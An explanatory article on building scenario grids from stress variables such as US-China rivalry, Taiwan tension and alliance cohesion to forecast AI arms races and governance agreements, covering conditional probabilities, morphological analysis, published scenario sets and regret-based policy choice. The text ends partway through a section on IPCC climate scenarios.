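# Scenario sets that combine a few stress variables to forecast AI governance and arms races

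## Scenario sets built from a few variables

A scenario set is a collection of alternative futures that a forecaster considers together. A common way to build one is to choose a few uncertain conditions, give each two or three possible states, and write out every combination. Forecasters can use such a set to ask whether governments will agree on common rules for advanced AI or race each other to build it. The conditions might include rivalry between the United States and China, tension over Taiwan, and the cohesion of American alliances.

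In most planning work, "scenario" means more than a combination of variable states. Spaniol and Rowland (2018), in *Defining scenario*, collected 77 definitions. In their synthesis, a scenario is a possible and plausible story about the future that concerns outside forces and belongs to a set whose members differ in meaningful ways. Convergence Analysis, an AI strategy research group, defines a scenario more simply as a combination of parameters, each set to a particular value, often with a story attached. This simpler definition allows arithmetic. In this sense, a joint scenario is one combination of states, such as severe US-China rivalry with a regional crisis and fractured alliances. It describes the world at some date without specifying how the world got there.

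A single forecast of whether the United States and China will sign a binding AI agreement by 2030 is either one probability or the outcome that seems most likely. A scenario set gives a separate answer for each set of circumstances, so a reader can see how much of a low probability comes from pessimism about US-China relations and how much from pessimism about treaties in general.

Part of the case for this extra work is that AI has proved hard to forecast. Convergence Analysis cites a tournament on existential risks in which AI specialists and experienced generalist forecasters argued for months without their views converging. According to *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026), a government facing deep uncertainty has to prepare for the range of forecasts, not only the most likely one. Convergence Analysis treats scenario work and forecasting as complements, because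 most strategies work in some scenarios and fail in others, and someone then has to judge which scenarios are more likely.

Official scenario sets may not judge how likely their scenarios are. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) presents five futures as tools for testing policy and treats their likelihood as out of scope. Readers can mistake scenarios for forecasts, and guidance from New Zealand's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (DPMC) lists this confusion among the method's limitations.

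### Stress variables and outcomes

A stress variable is a condition that can worsen and so push governments towards a race. The usual ones are rivalry, regional tension and alliance cohesion. An outcome is what the forecaster wants to predict, such as a binding AI agreement, a negotiated pause, an open race or an attack on AI facilities.

Nuclear history supplies precedents for several of these outcomes. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from it for AI. The Baruch Plan of the 1940s would have given an international organisation control of fissionable raw materials and all dangerous nuclear work. It failed partly because of growing Cold War tension and, on one reading, because the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to cement American dominance. Scenario sets try to capture this kind of link between a stress variable, here tension,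 and an outcome. The Non-Proliferation Treaty was more successful, on the same reading because the superpowers had by then become vulnerable to each other. The literature also includes a proposal for AI, named Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, under which each state's ability to strike the other's critical AI infrastructure would deter a bid for dominance.

A forecaster can easily include the outcome among the inputs by accident. The Government Office for Science builds its scenarios from six uncertainties, one of which is "global cooperation", the extent to which nations cooperate on AI. That works well for a ministry testing a labour-market policy, but it assumes the answer for a forecaster who wants to know whether nations will cooperate on AI. Similarly, if "severe US-China rivalry" already includes a scramble for better AI, an open race follows by definition. The forecaster has to define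 rivalry by other signs, such as trade restrictions, military incidents or broken-off talks.

Whether a parameter counts as an input also depends on which actor is using the scenarios. Convergence Analysis notes that one actor may be able to change a parameter that another must take as given. For example, the US government can partly control the cohesion of American alliances, which a small European state has to take as given.

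### The dispute over the phrase "AI arms race"

The idea of an arms race became prominent in the late nineteenth century, when Britain and its European rivals competed to build warships, according to CEPA's *AI and Arms Races*. Scholars have since defined the term more strictly. Michael Wallace's 1979 definition requires two or more nations of roughly comparable strength whose military spending grows abnormally fast at the same time because they are competing with each other. Wallace considered growth of 4 to 5% a year normal. In an arms race, annual growth exceeds 10% and can reach 25%.

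Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, applied this test to military AI and concluded that AI does not meet it. AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile, and it cannot be counted the way ships can. Spending was also small. One estimate put American defence research on AI at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7% of the defence budget, and Scharre still put AI's share at only about 1% in a later interview with Luisa Rodriguez. Scharre prefers the term "security dilemma", in which one state's efforts to protect itself make other states less safe, so they respond in kind. Hatz finds that scholars tend to agree that AI competition as a whole is not an arms race, while allowing that it could include one in military applications.

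The spending argument has weakened since 2021. Scharre set private investment aside because most of it does not go into weapons. But private firms now build the most capable systems, and the same system can have both office and military uses. Segal reports in *The AI Balance of Power* that the American military used Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, to support operations in Iran. Defence budgets alone therefore leave out much of the AI that matters to a military balance.

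Some scholars still describe AI competition as a race and mean it seriously. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that a country racing to build AI far beyond human ability might be overtaken by its rival, trigger a war, or lose control of the AI. Even they judge that China does not yet appear intent on such a race. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) emphasizes the setting more than the label, because arms races have historically been most strongly associated with war when they occur within an existing rivalry, as US-China competition over AI does.

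A more radical objection is that the two countries are not racing at all. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, argue that AI competition has no finish line and that a leader's discoveries leak to its rivals. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own four months later. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the view that the US-China race began as a fiction, promoted almost entirely in the West, and that the real race to human-level AI is between mostly US-based companies.

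American officials plainly believe in the race, though, and the critics themselves explain how that belief can help create one. Arbel and Tokson describe how each country's investment looks like aggression to the other, which invests in response, until both have ample evidence of a race. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026) raises the same concern that the framing will fulfil itself. A forecaster who thinks the race is a myth should therefore still include belief in it among the causes of a real race.

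"Will there be an AI arms race by 2030?" is a poor forecasting question because the answer may well be no on Wallace's definition but is already yes as many politicians use the term. A workable definition of an open race, or AI arms race, is that governments speed up the development or military use of advanced AI mainly because of what a rival is doing, and accept weaker safeguards to do so. The reasoning behind such a race, as Katja Grace set out in *TIME* in 2023, is that if a careful developer pauses, a more reckless one may take the lead. Because this definition requires a judgement about motives, a forecaster also needs an observable event to settle the question, such as a state crash programme like the "Manhattan Project-like" effort that a commission of the US Congress recommended in 2024.

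### From separate conditions to a forecast

In an example with invented numbers, a forecaster looking ahead to 2030 gives severe US-China rivalry a probability of 50%, a serious regional crisis (over Taiwan, say) 20%, and fractured US alliances 30%. Each variable has two states, stressed and calmer, so the calmer states have probabilities of 50%, 80% and 70%.

Each of these figures is a marginal probability: the probability of one variable's state, whatever the other variables do. A joint probability is the probability that several states hold together, such as severe rivalry and a regional crisis. A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another is true, and *Probability for Data Science* gives the standard formula:

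$$P(A \mid B) = \frac{P(A \text{ and } B)}{P(B)}$$

Suppose that severe rivalry has a probability of 50%, a regional crisis has a probability of 20%, and their joint probability is 10%. The probability of a crisis given severe rivalry is then 10% divided by 50%, or 20%. That equals the marginal probability of a crisis, so the two are independent, and learning whether rivalry is severe would not change the forecast of a crisis. If the joint probability were 15%, the conditional probability would rise to 30%, and the two would be dependent.

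In either case, a combination can never be more probable than any one of its parts. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) calls this conjunction rule perhaps the simplest and most basic qualitative law of probability, though people often break it when they judge combinations by feel. Every future that contains severe rivalry, a regional crisis and fractured alliances also contains a regional crisis, and some futures contain the crisis without the other two. The probability of all three stresses together therefore cannot exceed 20% in the example, however strongly they are correlated.

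If the three variables are independent, multiplying their marginal probabilities gives a much lower figure of 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.03, or 3%. Real rivalries, crises and alliances may well depend on one another, which would make this figure wrong, but independence is a clear starting point. Three variables with two states each produce eight joint scenarios. The table shows the probability of each scenario under independence and the chance of an open race by 2030 in that scenario, which is also invented.

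| US-China rivalry | Regional crisis | US alliances | Probability of the joint scenario | Chance of an open race in it | Contribution to the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | Yes | Fractured | 3% | 90% | 2.7 points |
| Severe | Yes | Intact | 7% | 70% | 4.9 points |
| Severe | No | Fractured | 12% | 60% | 7.2 points |
| Severe | No | Intact | 28% | 40% | 11.2 points |
| Milder | Yes | Fractured | 3% | 30% | 0.9 points |
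| Milder | Yes | Intact | 7% | 20% | 1.4 points |
| Milder | No | Fractured | 12% | 20% | 2.4 points |
| Milder | No | Intact | 28% | 10% | 2.8 points |

The last column applies the law of total probability. To forecast an outcome, multiply the probability of each joint scenario by the probability of the outcome in that scenario, and add up the results. With *O* for the outcome and *S*₁ to *S*₈ for the joint scenarios:

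$$P(O) = \sum_{i=1}^{8} P(S_i)\,P(O \mid S_i)$$

The eight contributions add up to 33.5%, so this imaginary forecaster sees about a one-in-three chance of an open race. The worst scenario, with all three stresses, contributes less than a tenth of that total. Severe rivalry on its own, with no crisis and with alliances intact, contributes a third because it is much more likely. The table also shows a problem with planning only for the most likely future, since two scenarios tie as most likely at 28% each, and the chance of a race is 10% in one and 40% in the other.

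The sum is valid only if the joint scenarios are mutually exclusive and cover every possibility. A full grid meets both conditions by construction. The five futures from the Government Office for Science do not, since the office describes them in its report as "not mutually exclusive" and expects the real future to mix elements of each. Adding up probabilities for the five futures would count some possibilities twice and leave others out.

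The law also doesn't specify where its inputs come from. Tversky and Kahneman point out that, outside random sampling, probability theory only constrains how the probabilities of uncertain events relate to one another. The 50% for severe rivalry and the 90% in the table's first row are judgements. Unless the variables are assumed to be independent, even this small example requires fifteen such judgements: seven for the joint scenarios (the eighth is the remainder of 100%) and eight for the outcome.

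Practitioners disagree about whether to fill in such a table. Some think scenarios should carry no probabilities, some assign a probability to every combination, and others drop the grid and trace causes through storylines, games and models. The dispute is over whether a probability means much for one-off events, whether numbers help or mislead planners, and whether a list of conditions can replace an account of how events lead to a race or a treaty.

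## Choosing the variables and discarding combinations

Planners have to choose the variables in such a table before anyone can argue over its probabilities. They usually start with a long list of things that might drive the outcome. They keep the drivers that are both important and uncertain, define two extreme states for each, and combine the states in every possible way. Then they discard the combinations that contradict themselves and work with a handful of the rest.

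Scenario builders have to discard some combinations because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of variables. $n$ variables with two states each produce $2^n$ joint scenarios, and $n$ variables with three states each produce $3^n$.

| Variables | Scenarios with two states each | Scenarios with three states each | Pairs of states to check (two states each) |
|---|---|---|---|
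| 3 | 8 | 27 | 12 |
| 5 | 32 | 243 | 40 |
| 6 | 64 | 729 | 60 |
| 9 | 512 | 19,683 | 144 |
| 14 | 16,384 | 4,782,969 | 364 |

The last column counts the ways of pairing a state of one variable with a state of another. This number grows much more slowly than the number of scenarios, so planners with large grids check pairs of states before whole scenarios.

### From 27 uncertainties to five scenarios

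*AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025), the earlier of two sets from the UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science), describes in some detail how the team chose its variables. The team consulted more than 70 experts and worked quickly to be ready for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. It began with 27 uncertainties. As separate yes-or-no variables, these would have produced more than 134 million combinations, so the team grouped them into five: capability, ownership and access, safety, use, and geopolitics. It treated drivers that seemed fairly certain, such as further gains in capability over the next few years, as background to every scenario.

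Clustering made the scenarios less useful for forecasting an arms race because it merged variables that can move separately. The geopolitics cluster combined cooperation on AI, cooperation on other problems such as climate change, the level of conflict in the world, and reliance on global supply chains. Its axis ran from aligned regulation and less conflict to divergent regulation and more conflict. Neither end covers hostile states that agree on rules, as the superpowers did in the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

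The team then gave each of the five variables two extreme outcomes for 2030, which produced 32 combinations. Access, for instance, ranged from systems controlled by big technology firms to open-source systems that many people can run themselves. GO-Science called these axes "unrealistically binary" but needed them to narrow the range of possible scenarios.

To narrow the 32 combinations, the team used general morphological analysis, a method for problems with many variables that are hard to quantify. Its core is a pairwise consistency check, in which analysts judge whether each end of one axis could hold together with each end of every other axis. When they rule out a pair, they also discard every combination that contains it. With five two-state variables, ruling out one pair removes eight of the 32 combinations, because the other three variables have $2^3$ possible settings. The checks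 left 13 combinations, and experts voted to help choose five that were "sufficiently diverse and interesting".

The experts also judged which ends of the variables fitted together best. They paired open access with lower capability, because start-ups and open-source developers could catch up with the big firms more easily if capabilities stayed low. Yet one of the five final scenarios scores 5 out of 5 for both open access and capability. A stricter panel might have discarded that combination. That would have been a mistake, because by 2026 the Government Office for Science was describing China as the leader in open-weight systems, whose trained parameters anyone can download, and as having ended America's uncontested lead in AI.

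None of the five scenarios scores above 3 for global cooperation, and two score 1. GO-Science left out largely favourable futures because it wanted to test policies against difficult ones. This makes sense for a stress test, but a forecaster who treated the five scenarios as a sample of possible futures would wrongly conclude that close cooperation almost never happens.

### The 2026 revision

In June 2026 the Government Office for Science published a revised scenario set with six uncertainties. Officials separated labour displacement from adoption, because how widely people use AI is a different question from what it does to jobs. They moved constraints such as computing power and data from the access variable to capability, because they correlate more directly with capability. They also renamed several variables, for example changing "geopolitics" to "global cooperation".

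Each variable now has a five-point scale. The first set also scored its finished scenarios from 1 to 5, but officials rewrote the definitions of the two ends. A 1 or a 5 marks the edge of what is plausible by 2030 rather than an absolute limit. People already use AI so widely that even a 1 for adoption means regular use. At the top of the cooperation scale, nations agree on shared standards while strategic competition and military uses of AI persist, so the scale can represent rivals that sign a treaty. The bottom still combines rivalry, conflict and disrupted supply chains.

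Six five-point scales allow 15,625 combinations, from which the office again drew five scenarios. It added one with entirely new themes, Augmented Growth, to balance the risks with opportunities. In that scenario, allies agree on international safety standards, though checking compliance remains difficult. The office admits that its scenarios generally tie higher capability to higher adoption, even though laws, culture or limited access could hold adoption back. The first set included a scenario that scored 5 for capability but 2 for use.

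### Larger grids

Morphological analysis can handle far bigger problems. Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, described the future of AI with 14 variables, from the speed of progress to corporate governance. Four of the variables have four states and ten have three, which gives $4^4 \times 3^{10}$ = 15,116,544 combinations. Nobody could read 15 million scenarios, but the 46 states form only 981 pairs. (The paper's text gives 47 states, but its results and its multiplication use 46.)

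Kilian and colleagues asked specialists to rate each state's likelihood and impact, and received 79 responses on likelihood and 42 on impact. Among four kinds of race dynamics, an arms race had the highest likelihood rating, 67 out of 100, and cooperation the lowest, 37. To score a pair of states, they averaged the two states' likelihood ratings. These averages can rank pairs, but they aren't the pairs' probabilities. For example, an arms race (67) and a fast takeoff, a sudden surge in AI ability (45), average 56. This is higher than the rating for the takeoff alone, which would break the conjunction rule if the ratings were probabilities. Cross-impact methods instead estimate how much one state raises or lowers the chance of another.

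Some of the specialists objected that the variables overlapped. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, tried to limit overlap in its own set. Its researchers started with 25 parameters that could change major policy or investment decisions and cut them to nine yes-or-no variables that were as causally independent as possible. They dropped "upstream" factors, which act through others on the list, and "downstream" factors, which mostly follow from others. Job losses, for example, depend largely on how autonomously AI systems can work. The nine variables give 512 combinations, which the researchers screened in pairs and triplets and grouped into ten storylines. After expert feedback, these became the five scenarios in Özcan, Juijn and colleagues' *Advanced AI* (2025), several of which have alternative endings.

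Triplets matter because three states can be incompatible even when every pair is compatible. The centre ruled out scenarios in which one developer is a full year ahead of all competitors, the US leads China by less than a year, and there is no international AI agreement. Any two of these can hold together, but all three could hold only if the leading developer were an international project, which would need an agreement.

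The nine variables have a more serious problem for a forecaster of arms races or governance, because two of them are outcomes the forecaster is trying to predict. One is an escalating US-China AI rivalry, and the other is a binding safety agreement among at least 20 countries or regions, including the United States, the EU and China. The Centre for Future Generations also dropped a Chinese move against Taiwan, which it treated as an upstream factor. That choice suits a policymaker deciding what to do in an arms race, but a forecaster needs the upstream causes to judge whether one will happen.

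### Eight worlds and three Taiwan crises

A small grid can keep every combination. In their *Foreign Affairs* essay *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Sullivan and Feldman (2026) build theirs from three questions. Will AI progress lead to superintelligence, meaning AI that far outpaces humans, or level off for a long period? Can rivals easily copy breakthroughs? Is China racing to build the most advanced systems? The essay works out an American strategy for each of the eight combinations. Sullivan was the US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025.

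| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | Resulting contest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Something between an arms race and a space race |
| Two | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | The United States alone at the top |
| Three | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Rapid spread of dangerous systems |
| Four | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | A brief American lead |
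| Five | Levels off | Hard | Racing | A long innovation race |
| Six | Levels off | Hard | Not racing | A comfortable American lead |
| Seven | Levels off | Easy | Racing | A race to spread systems abroad |
| Eight | Levels off | Easy | Not racing | A contest over deployment, as with 5G |

Sullivan and Feldman think a US-Chinese agreement to limit development would be fragile in World One, partly because each side could gain so much by breaking it. They consider a deal more viable in World Three, where copying is easy and both governments would worry about rogue states and non-state groups getting the technology. Ease of catching up therefore affects the chance of an agreement, but rivalry, regional tension and alliance cohesion do not directly measure how easy it is to catch up.

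Whether China is racing is a less useful input because it is already half of the outcome being forecast, an open race. Sullivan and Feldman also expect Beijing's choice to depend partly on how it judges the other two questions. They write that in World Two, China "would likely flip into racing mode overnight" if the United States reached superintelligence. World Two could then be a short phase before something like World One.

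In *Deterrence Failure in a Cross-Strait Conflict*, Boyd, Gady and Nouwens (2023) wrote three scenarios without building a full grid. They worked for the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank, and discussed the scenarios with experts at a workshop. The scenarios set crises over Taiwan in 2027, 2032 and 2037. Boyd, Gady and Nouwens chose American alliances, the military balance and emerging technology as their key variables because the United States and its allies can influence them. China's domestic situation and Washington's relationship with Taiwan also vary. The scenarios end in a blockade, a full invasion and a campaign of air and missile strikes.

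All three scenarios end in Chinese military action, so the set has no peaceful case for comparison and cannot show which conditions make an attack more likely. Its variables also move together. By 2037 alliances, the military balance and technology have all turned in China's favour. Boyd and colleagues attribute the military shift partly to the weaker alliances, because the United States has lost access to bases in the region. A forecaster who treated alliances and the military balance as separate stresses would count part of the same change twice.

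### Testing rivalry, regional tension and alliance cohesion

These cases suggest that a good stress variable changes the outcome, and that its state is uncertain and observable by an outsider. It must also be distinct from the outcome, and it should not duplicate another variable. Rivalry, regional tension and alliance cohesion all need careful definitions to meet these criteria.

The invented example with eight scenarios shows how much each variable changes the outcome. An open race has a 52% chance if rivalry is severe and 15% if it is milder, a gap of 37 points. The gap is 20 points for a regional crisis (49.5% against 29.5%) and 15 points for fractured alliances (44% against 29%). Dropping alliances would halve the number of scenarios and leave the overall forecast at 33.5%, but the forecaster could no longer say how a break between Washington and Tokyo would change that figure.

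Rivalry has the largest effect in the example but is the hardest variable to define. There is little doubt that the United States and China will compete, since the Government Office for Science expects global competition to continue with those two countries in the lead. Only the severity of their rivalry is worth forecasting. The Centre for Future Generations defines rivalry in measurable terms, as both governments having launched big projects to outpace each other in AI, such as investments of more than $10 billion or the nationalisation of companies. That is very close to an open race, so it cannot be used as an input to a forecast of races.

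A better definition of severe rivalry leaves out AI. A forecaster could call it severe if, over a chosen year, the two presidents do not meet and either side suspends military talks, or if either government bans trade in a major category of goods unrelated to AI. The year should end before the period in which the forecaster is looking for a race, because a race would damage relations.

For regional tension, the Centre for Future Generations has a more usable definition, in which China invades, blockades or quarantines Taiwan and access to Taiwanese AI chips is severely disrupted. A forecaster should drop the part about chips, which mixes the crisis with one of its effects on AI. The definition also should not depend on who is to blame. In the 2027 scenario from Boyd and colleagues, a Chinese aircraft carrier explodes and sinks for unknown reasons during a show of force off Taiwan, and China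 responds with a blockade. The blockade counts as a crisis whatever caused the explosion. If military clashes around Taiwan count towards a regional crisis, they should not also count as signs of severe rivalry, because a single clash could then switch both variables to their stressed states.

Only the set from Boyd and colleagues treats alliance cohesion as a separate variable. In their 2037 scenario, the Philippines refuses American forces access to its territory, and the United States and Japan hold fewer joint exercises. Both changes are observable, so a forecaster could call alliances fractured if Japan, the Philippines, South Korea or Australia suspends American access to a base, or if the number of major US-Japanese exercises falls by half within two years. These peacetime measures may be misleading, however. Boyd and colleagues doubt that many states in the region would openly support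 a larger American presence even after fighting had begun.

It is also unclear whether weaker alliances would make racing more or less likely. Sullivan and Feldman consider allied coordination essential for the United States to stop China from getting around strict export controls, so fractured alliances would probably make it easier for China to catch up. That could encourage China to race, but it could also make a deal more attractive, as in World Three. Alliance cohesion can still stay in the grid if the forecaster justifies each conditional probability and does not assume that more stress always means more racing.

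### What two-state variables lose

All of these definitions reduce matters of degree to yes or no. Under a $10 billion threshold, an $11 billion project counts but a $9 billion one does not. Limiting a variable to two states can also leave out an important case. The Centre for Future Generations has a variable for a narrow American lead over China but no separate state for a Chinese lead, which could affect both governments quite differently.

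How much detail is lost by reducing a variable to two states depends on the variable. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, published in July 2026, more than 350 experts predicted the state of AI in 2035 on scales from 0 to 100. Their answers on how widely the ability to build the most advanced AI would spread clustered towards the two ends of the scale, with only 10% between 40 and 60, so two states would lose fairly little detail. On the coherence of AI governance, answers clustered around 30, and more than 80% fell below 50. A split at the midpoint would put most of these answers in the same "weak governance" state and hide the difference between a score of 10 and a score of 40. The spread of expert opinion can help a forecaster decide where to split a variable, although it is not the same as the spread of possible futures.

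Adding states increases the number of judgements required. In the invented example, three variables with two states each required fifteen judgements. With three states each, they would make 27 scenarios and require 53 judgements, 26 for the joint scenarios and 27 for the outcome. If only one variable gets a third state, there are 12 scenarios and 23 judgements. Regional tension may be the best candidate for a third state, since a quarantine of Taiwan is a very different event from an invasion. To avoid the extra judgements, Sullivan and Feldman suggest keeping two states and letting the probabilities reflect intermediate cases. A partial Chinese effort, for example, would raise the odds that China stays close behind the United States.

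### Combinations that only seem odd

If the definitions of two states contradict each other, their joint probability is zero and the forecaster can safely remove the pair. Planners often remove other combinations too. GO-Science also removed combinations that seemed particularly implausible, and the Centre for Future Generations removed some that seemed irrelevant, such as futures in which anyone can download a powerful model but nobody misuses one on a large scale. The centre left these out because they were less useful to policymakers, not because it considered them improbable. This is a reasonable way to keep a set of stories short, but leaving a likely combination out of a forecast makes the total probability wrong.

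Judgements of plausibility can do even more harm to a scenario set, because ruling out one pair of states removes a quarter of the combinations when every variable has two states. The Centre for Future Generations ruled out an AI arms race without automated AI research, reasoning that AI would probably not become a national security priority until it greatly sped up its own development. This removes 128 of the 512 combinations, including half of those with an arms race. But governments can race in anticipation of that speed-up. A congressional commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like" effort in 2024, well before AI could make the whole research process three times faster, which is the centre's test for automated research. Although this was only a recommendation, it is reason enough to keep the combination.

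Discarding many unlikely combinations can also remove a large share of the total probability. GO-Science dropped 19 of its 32 combinations before the experts voted. If each of those had a 1% chance (an invented figure), the remaining 13 would leave out 19% of the probability. A forecaster who cannot work with the full grid can merge the discarded combinations into one "other" scenario, then estimate its probability and the chance of a race within it. If that scenario starts to look likely, the forecaster can split it up again.

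## The case for scenarios without probabilities

Many planners would not assign probabilities to the scenarios in such a table. They use scenarios to test plans, and if a plan works tolerably well in every scenario, they do not need to know which one is coming. They think the probabilities would be invented and would draw attention to whichever scenario had the highest number.

The case for leaving out probabilities usually starts from deep uncertainty. Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004), in *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, define this as when decision-makers do not know, or cannot agree on, how a system works, how probable its inputs are, or how to value the results. AI governance meets all three conditions. It is unclear whether fractured alliances would encourage a race or a deal, there is no long record of AI treaties from which to calculate a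 frequency, and Washington and Beijing would rank the outcomes differently.

The Government Office for Science gives a similar reason for leaving likelihoods out of its 2026 set, arguing that neither more data nor calculated probabilities can resolve this kind of uncertainty. This claim is too strong, because a forecaster could learn a good deal about which future was coming from a blockade of Taiwan or a US-China summit. It is easier to defend the narrower claim that nobody can check a figure such as 30% for fractured alliances against a long record of similar cases.

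Lempert and colleagues add that such probabilities can do harm. A government that trusts a poor estimate may prepare for one future and neglect the rest. Officials tend to believe experts whose probabilities suit their existing priorities, so a minister who wants chip controls may listen mainly to experts who think China cannot catch up. People also tend to treat a probability as fact once it is written down.

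### Wack's scenarios at Shell

The best-known example of planning this way comes from the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell. The economist Pierre Wack ran the planning division responsible for its scenarios from 1971 to 1981. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) argues that forecasts are dangerous because they are so often right. Forecasters assume that tomorrow will resemble today, so their forecasts are accurate in quiet years but fail at turning points. For example, in the summer of 1981, the median of five prominent forecasts was that the US economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%.

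Wack was also critical of simple grids. Shell's French company tried one in 1970, combining large or small supplies of natural gas with a liberalised or unchanged French oil regime. The four scenarios gave managers only "obvious, simplistic, and conflicting strategic solutions". It was more useful to study the uncertainties until some outcomes proved predictable. Wack's team examined the oil exporters one by one and found that none had both ample reserves and an ample ability to spend the income. Saudi Arabia had the oil but could not usefully spend all the money, while Indonesia needed the money but had much less oil. The team concluded that exporters would hold back production and prices would jump, though it could not say when. Wack compares this reasoning to expecting effects downstream within days of heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges.

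In September 1972 the team showed Shell's top managers six scenarios. Three included an oil supply crisis in 1975, and three assumed that enough energy would somehow be available. One of the optimistic scenarios required what the planners called three miracles: huge finds in every oil region, exporters willing to drain their reserves, and no war or accident that required spare capacity. Shell's exploration staff put the chance of sufficient finds at 30% in each region, but very low in all of them at once.

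Even so, no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on the scenarios. For 1973 the planners made the crisis their baseline and added two "phantom" scenarios, in which it came 5 or 15 years late, to measure how much Shell would regret preparing for a crisis that did not arrive. The oil embargo that October convinced the remaining doubters.

Wack relied on judgements of probability throughout. He considered the crisis scenarios the most likely, used the 30% estimates to discredit an optimistic one, and by 1973 regarded the crisis as inevitable. Shell's experience is therefore a good argument against relying on a single forecast, but a weaker one against using probabilities in general.

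### RAND's eight futures

Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) deliberately chose extreme futures in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, written for RAND, an American research organisation. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform any intellectual task humans can. Their eight scenarios combine two patterns of AGI development with four geopolitical outcomes.

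| Geopolitical result | Several actors develop AGI | One actor develops AGI |
|---|---|---|
| The United States gains power | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
| US adversaries gain power | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage |
| Both lose power | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| Development halts | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

The method draws on assumption-based planning, which RAND researchers set out in 1993. Planners list the assumptions a plan depends on, ask which might fail, and choose signposts, which are events that would warn of a failure. They can do this without assigning probabilities. For example, an American plan built on chip controls might assume that China cannot make enough advanced chips itself. A Chinese factory producing them in bulk would be a signpost that this assumption was failing.

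Pavel and colleagues assumed that AGI is possible and will transform the world. They reviewed the literature, drafted scenarios, tested them in 26 interviews with AI researchers and geopolitical thinkers, and revised them. They looked for the futures with the largest impact rather than the most probable ones, because even a small chance of catastrophe can justify a response. They also quote the economist Thomas Schelling's warning that planners tend "to confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". Experts might, for example, give an attack on AI facilities a low probability mainly because it is unfamiliar.

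Still, the argument from small chances needs at least a rough probability, since a one-in-twenty chance of catastrophe justifies far more spending than a one-in-a-billion chance. The eight scenarios cannot provide one. Two of them end with a halt to AGI development, but that does not make the chance of a halt 25%. Pavel and colleagues do not claim to cover every possible future, and they acknowledge that interviewing mainly AI experts may have tilted the scenarios towards technical factors.

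### Choosing a policy by its regrets

A government can choose between policies without assigning probabilities to scenarios. In another illustration with invented numbers, the United States must choose between strict controls on chip exports and wide diffusion, meaning selling its chips and AI systems to most of the world. The best choice depends on whether rivals find it hard or easy to catch up, one of the three questions in Sullivan and Feldman's grid. Higher scores are better for the United States.

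| Policy | Score if catching up is hard | Score if catching up is easy | Regret if hard | Regret if easy | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict chip controls | 9 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Wide diffusion | 6 | 5 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Regret is the difference between a policy's score in a scenario and the best score any policy gets there. If catching up is easy, strict controls score 1 and diffusion scores 5, so controls have a regret of 4. If catching up is hard, diffusion scores 6 and controls score 9, so diffusion has a regret of 3. The minimax regret rule picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest, which here is diffusion.

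The rule needs no probabilities, but with two policies and two scenarios it always makes the same choice as someone who considers the scenarios equally likely and compares average scores. That is a poor choice if there is good evidence for one scenario. Let $p$ be the probability that catching up is hard. Strict controls have the higher expected score when

$$9p + 1(1-p) > 6p + 5(1-p)$$

This simplifies to $7p > 4$, so strict controls are better once $p$ exceeds 4/7, or about 57%. At 80%, their expected score is 7.4, compared with 5.8 for diffusion.

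Lempert and colleagues bring in probabilities at this late stage. They would first look for a policy that performs fairly well across many scenarios, and then ask how probable the scenarios where it does badly would have to be to justify abandoning it. In the illustration, an adviser who puts $p$ at 20% and one who puts it at 50% both favour diffusion, so they do not need to settle their disagreement. An earlier climate study by Lempert and Schlesinger found that the choice of near-term policy depended mainly on the likelihood of drastic climate damage and of high climate variability, and very little on the other uncertainties considered.

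Another weakness of minimax regret is that an option nobody chooses can change the result. Suppose the government also considers a total ban on chip exports, which scores 11 if catching up is hard and 0 if it is easy. The largest regret is now 5 for the ban, 5 for diffusion and still 4 for strict controls. The rule therefore switches from diffusion to strict controls, although the expected scores of those two policies have not changed.

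The table also assumes that the policy does not affect which scenario comes true, but chip controls are meant to make catching up harder. *Global-Change Scenarios*, a report from the US Climate Change Science Program, describes the same problem in climate planning, where a policy to cut emissions changes the emissions scenarios used to judge it. The illustration works only if "hard" refers to something the controls do not affect, such as how easily rivals can copy new ideas.

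### The dispute over climate scenarios

Climate scientists have had a similar argument. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions. The scientists who wrote them argued that nobody could assign likelihoods to them. Using these scenarios, the panel projected warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C over the next century. Its previous range had reached only 3.5°C, and readers could not tell how likely 5.8°C was.

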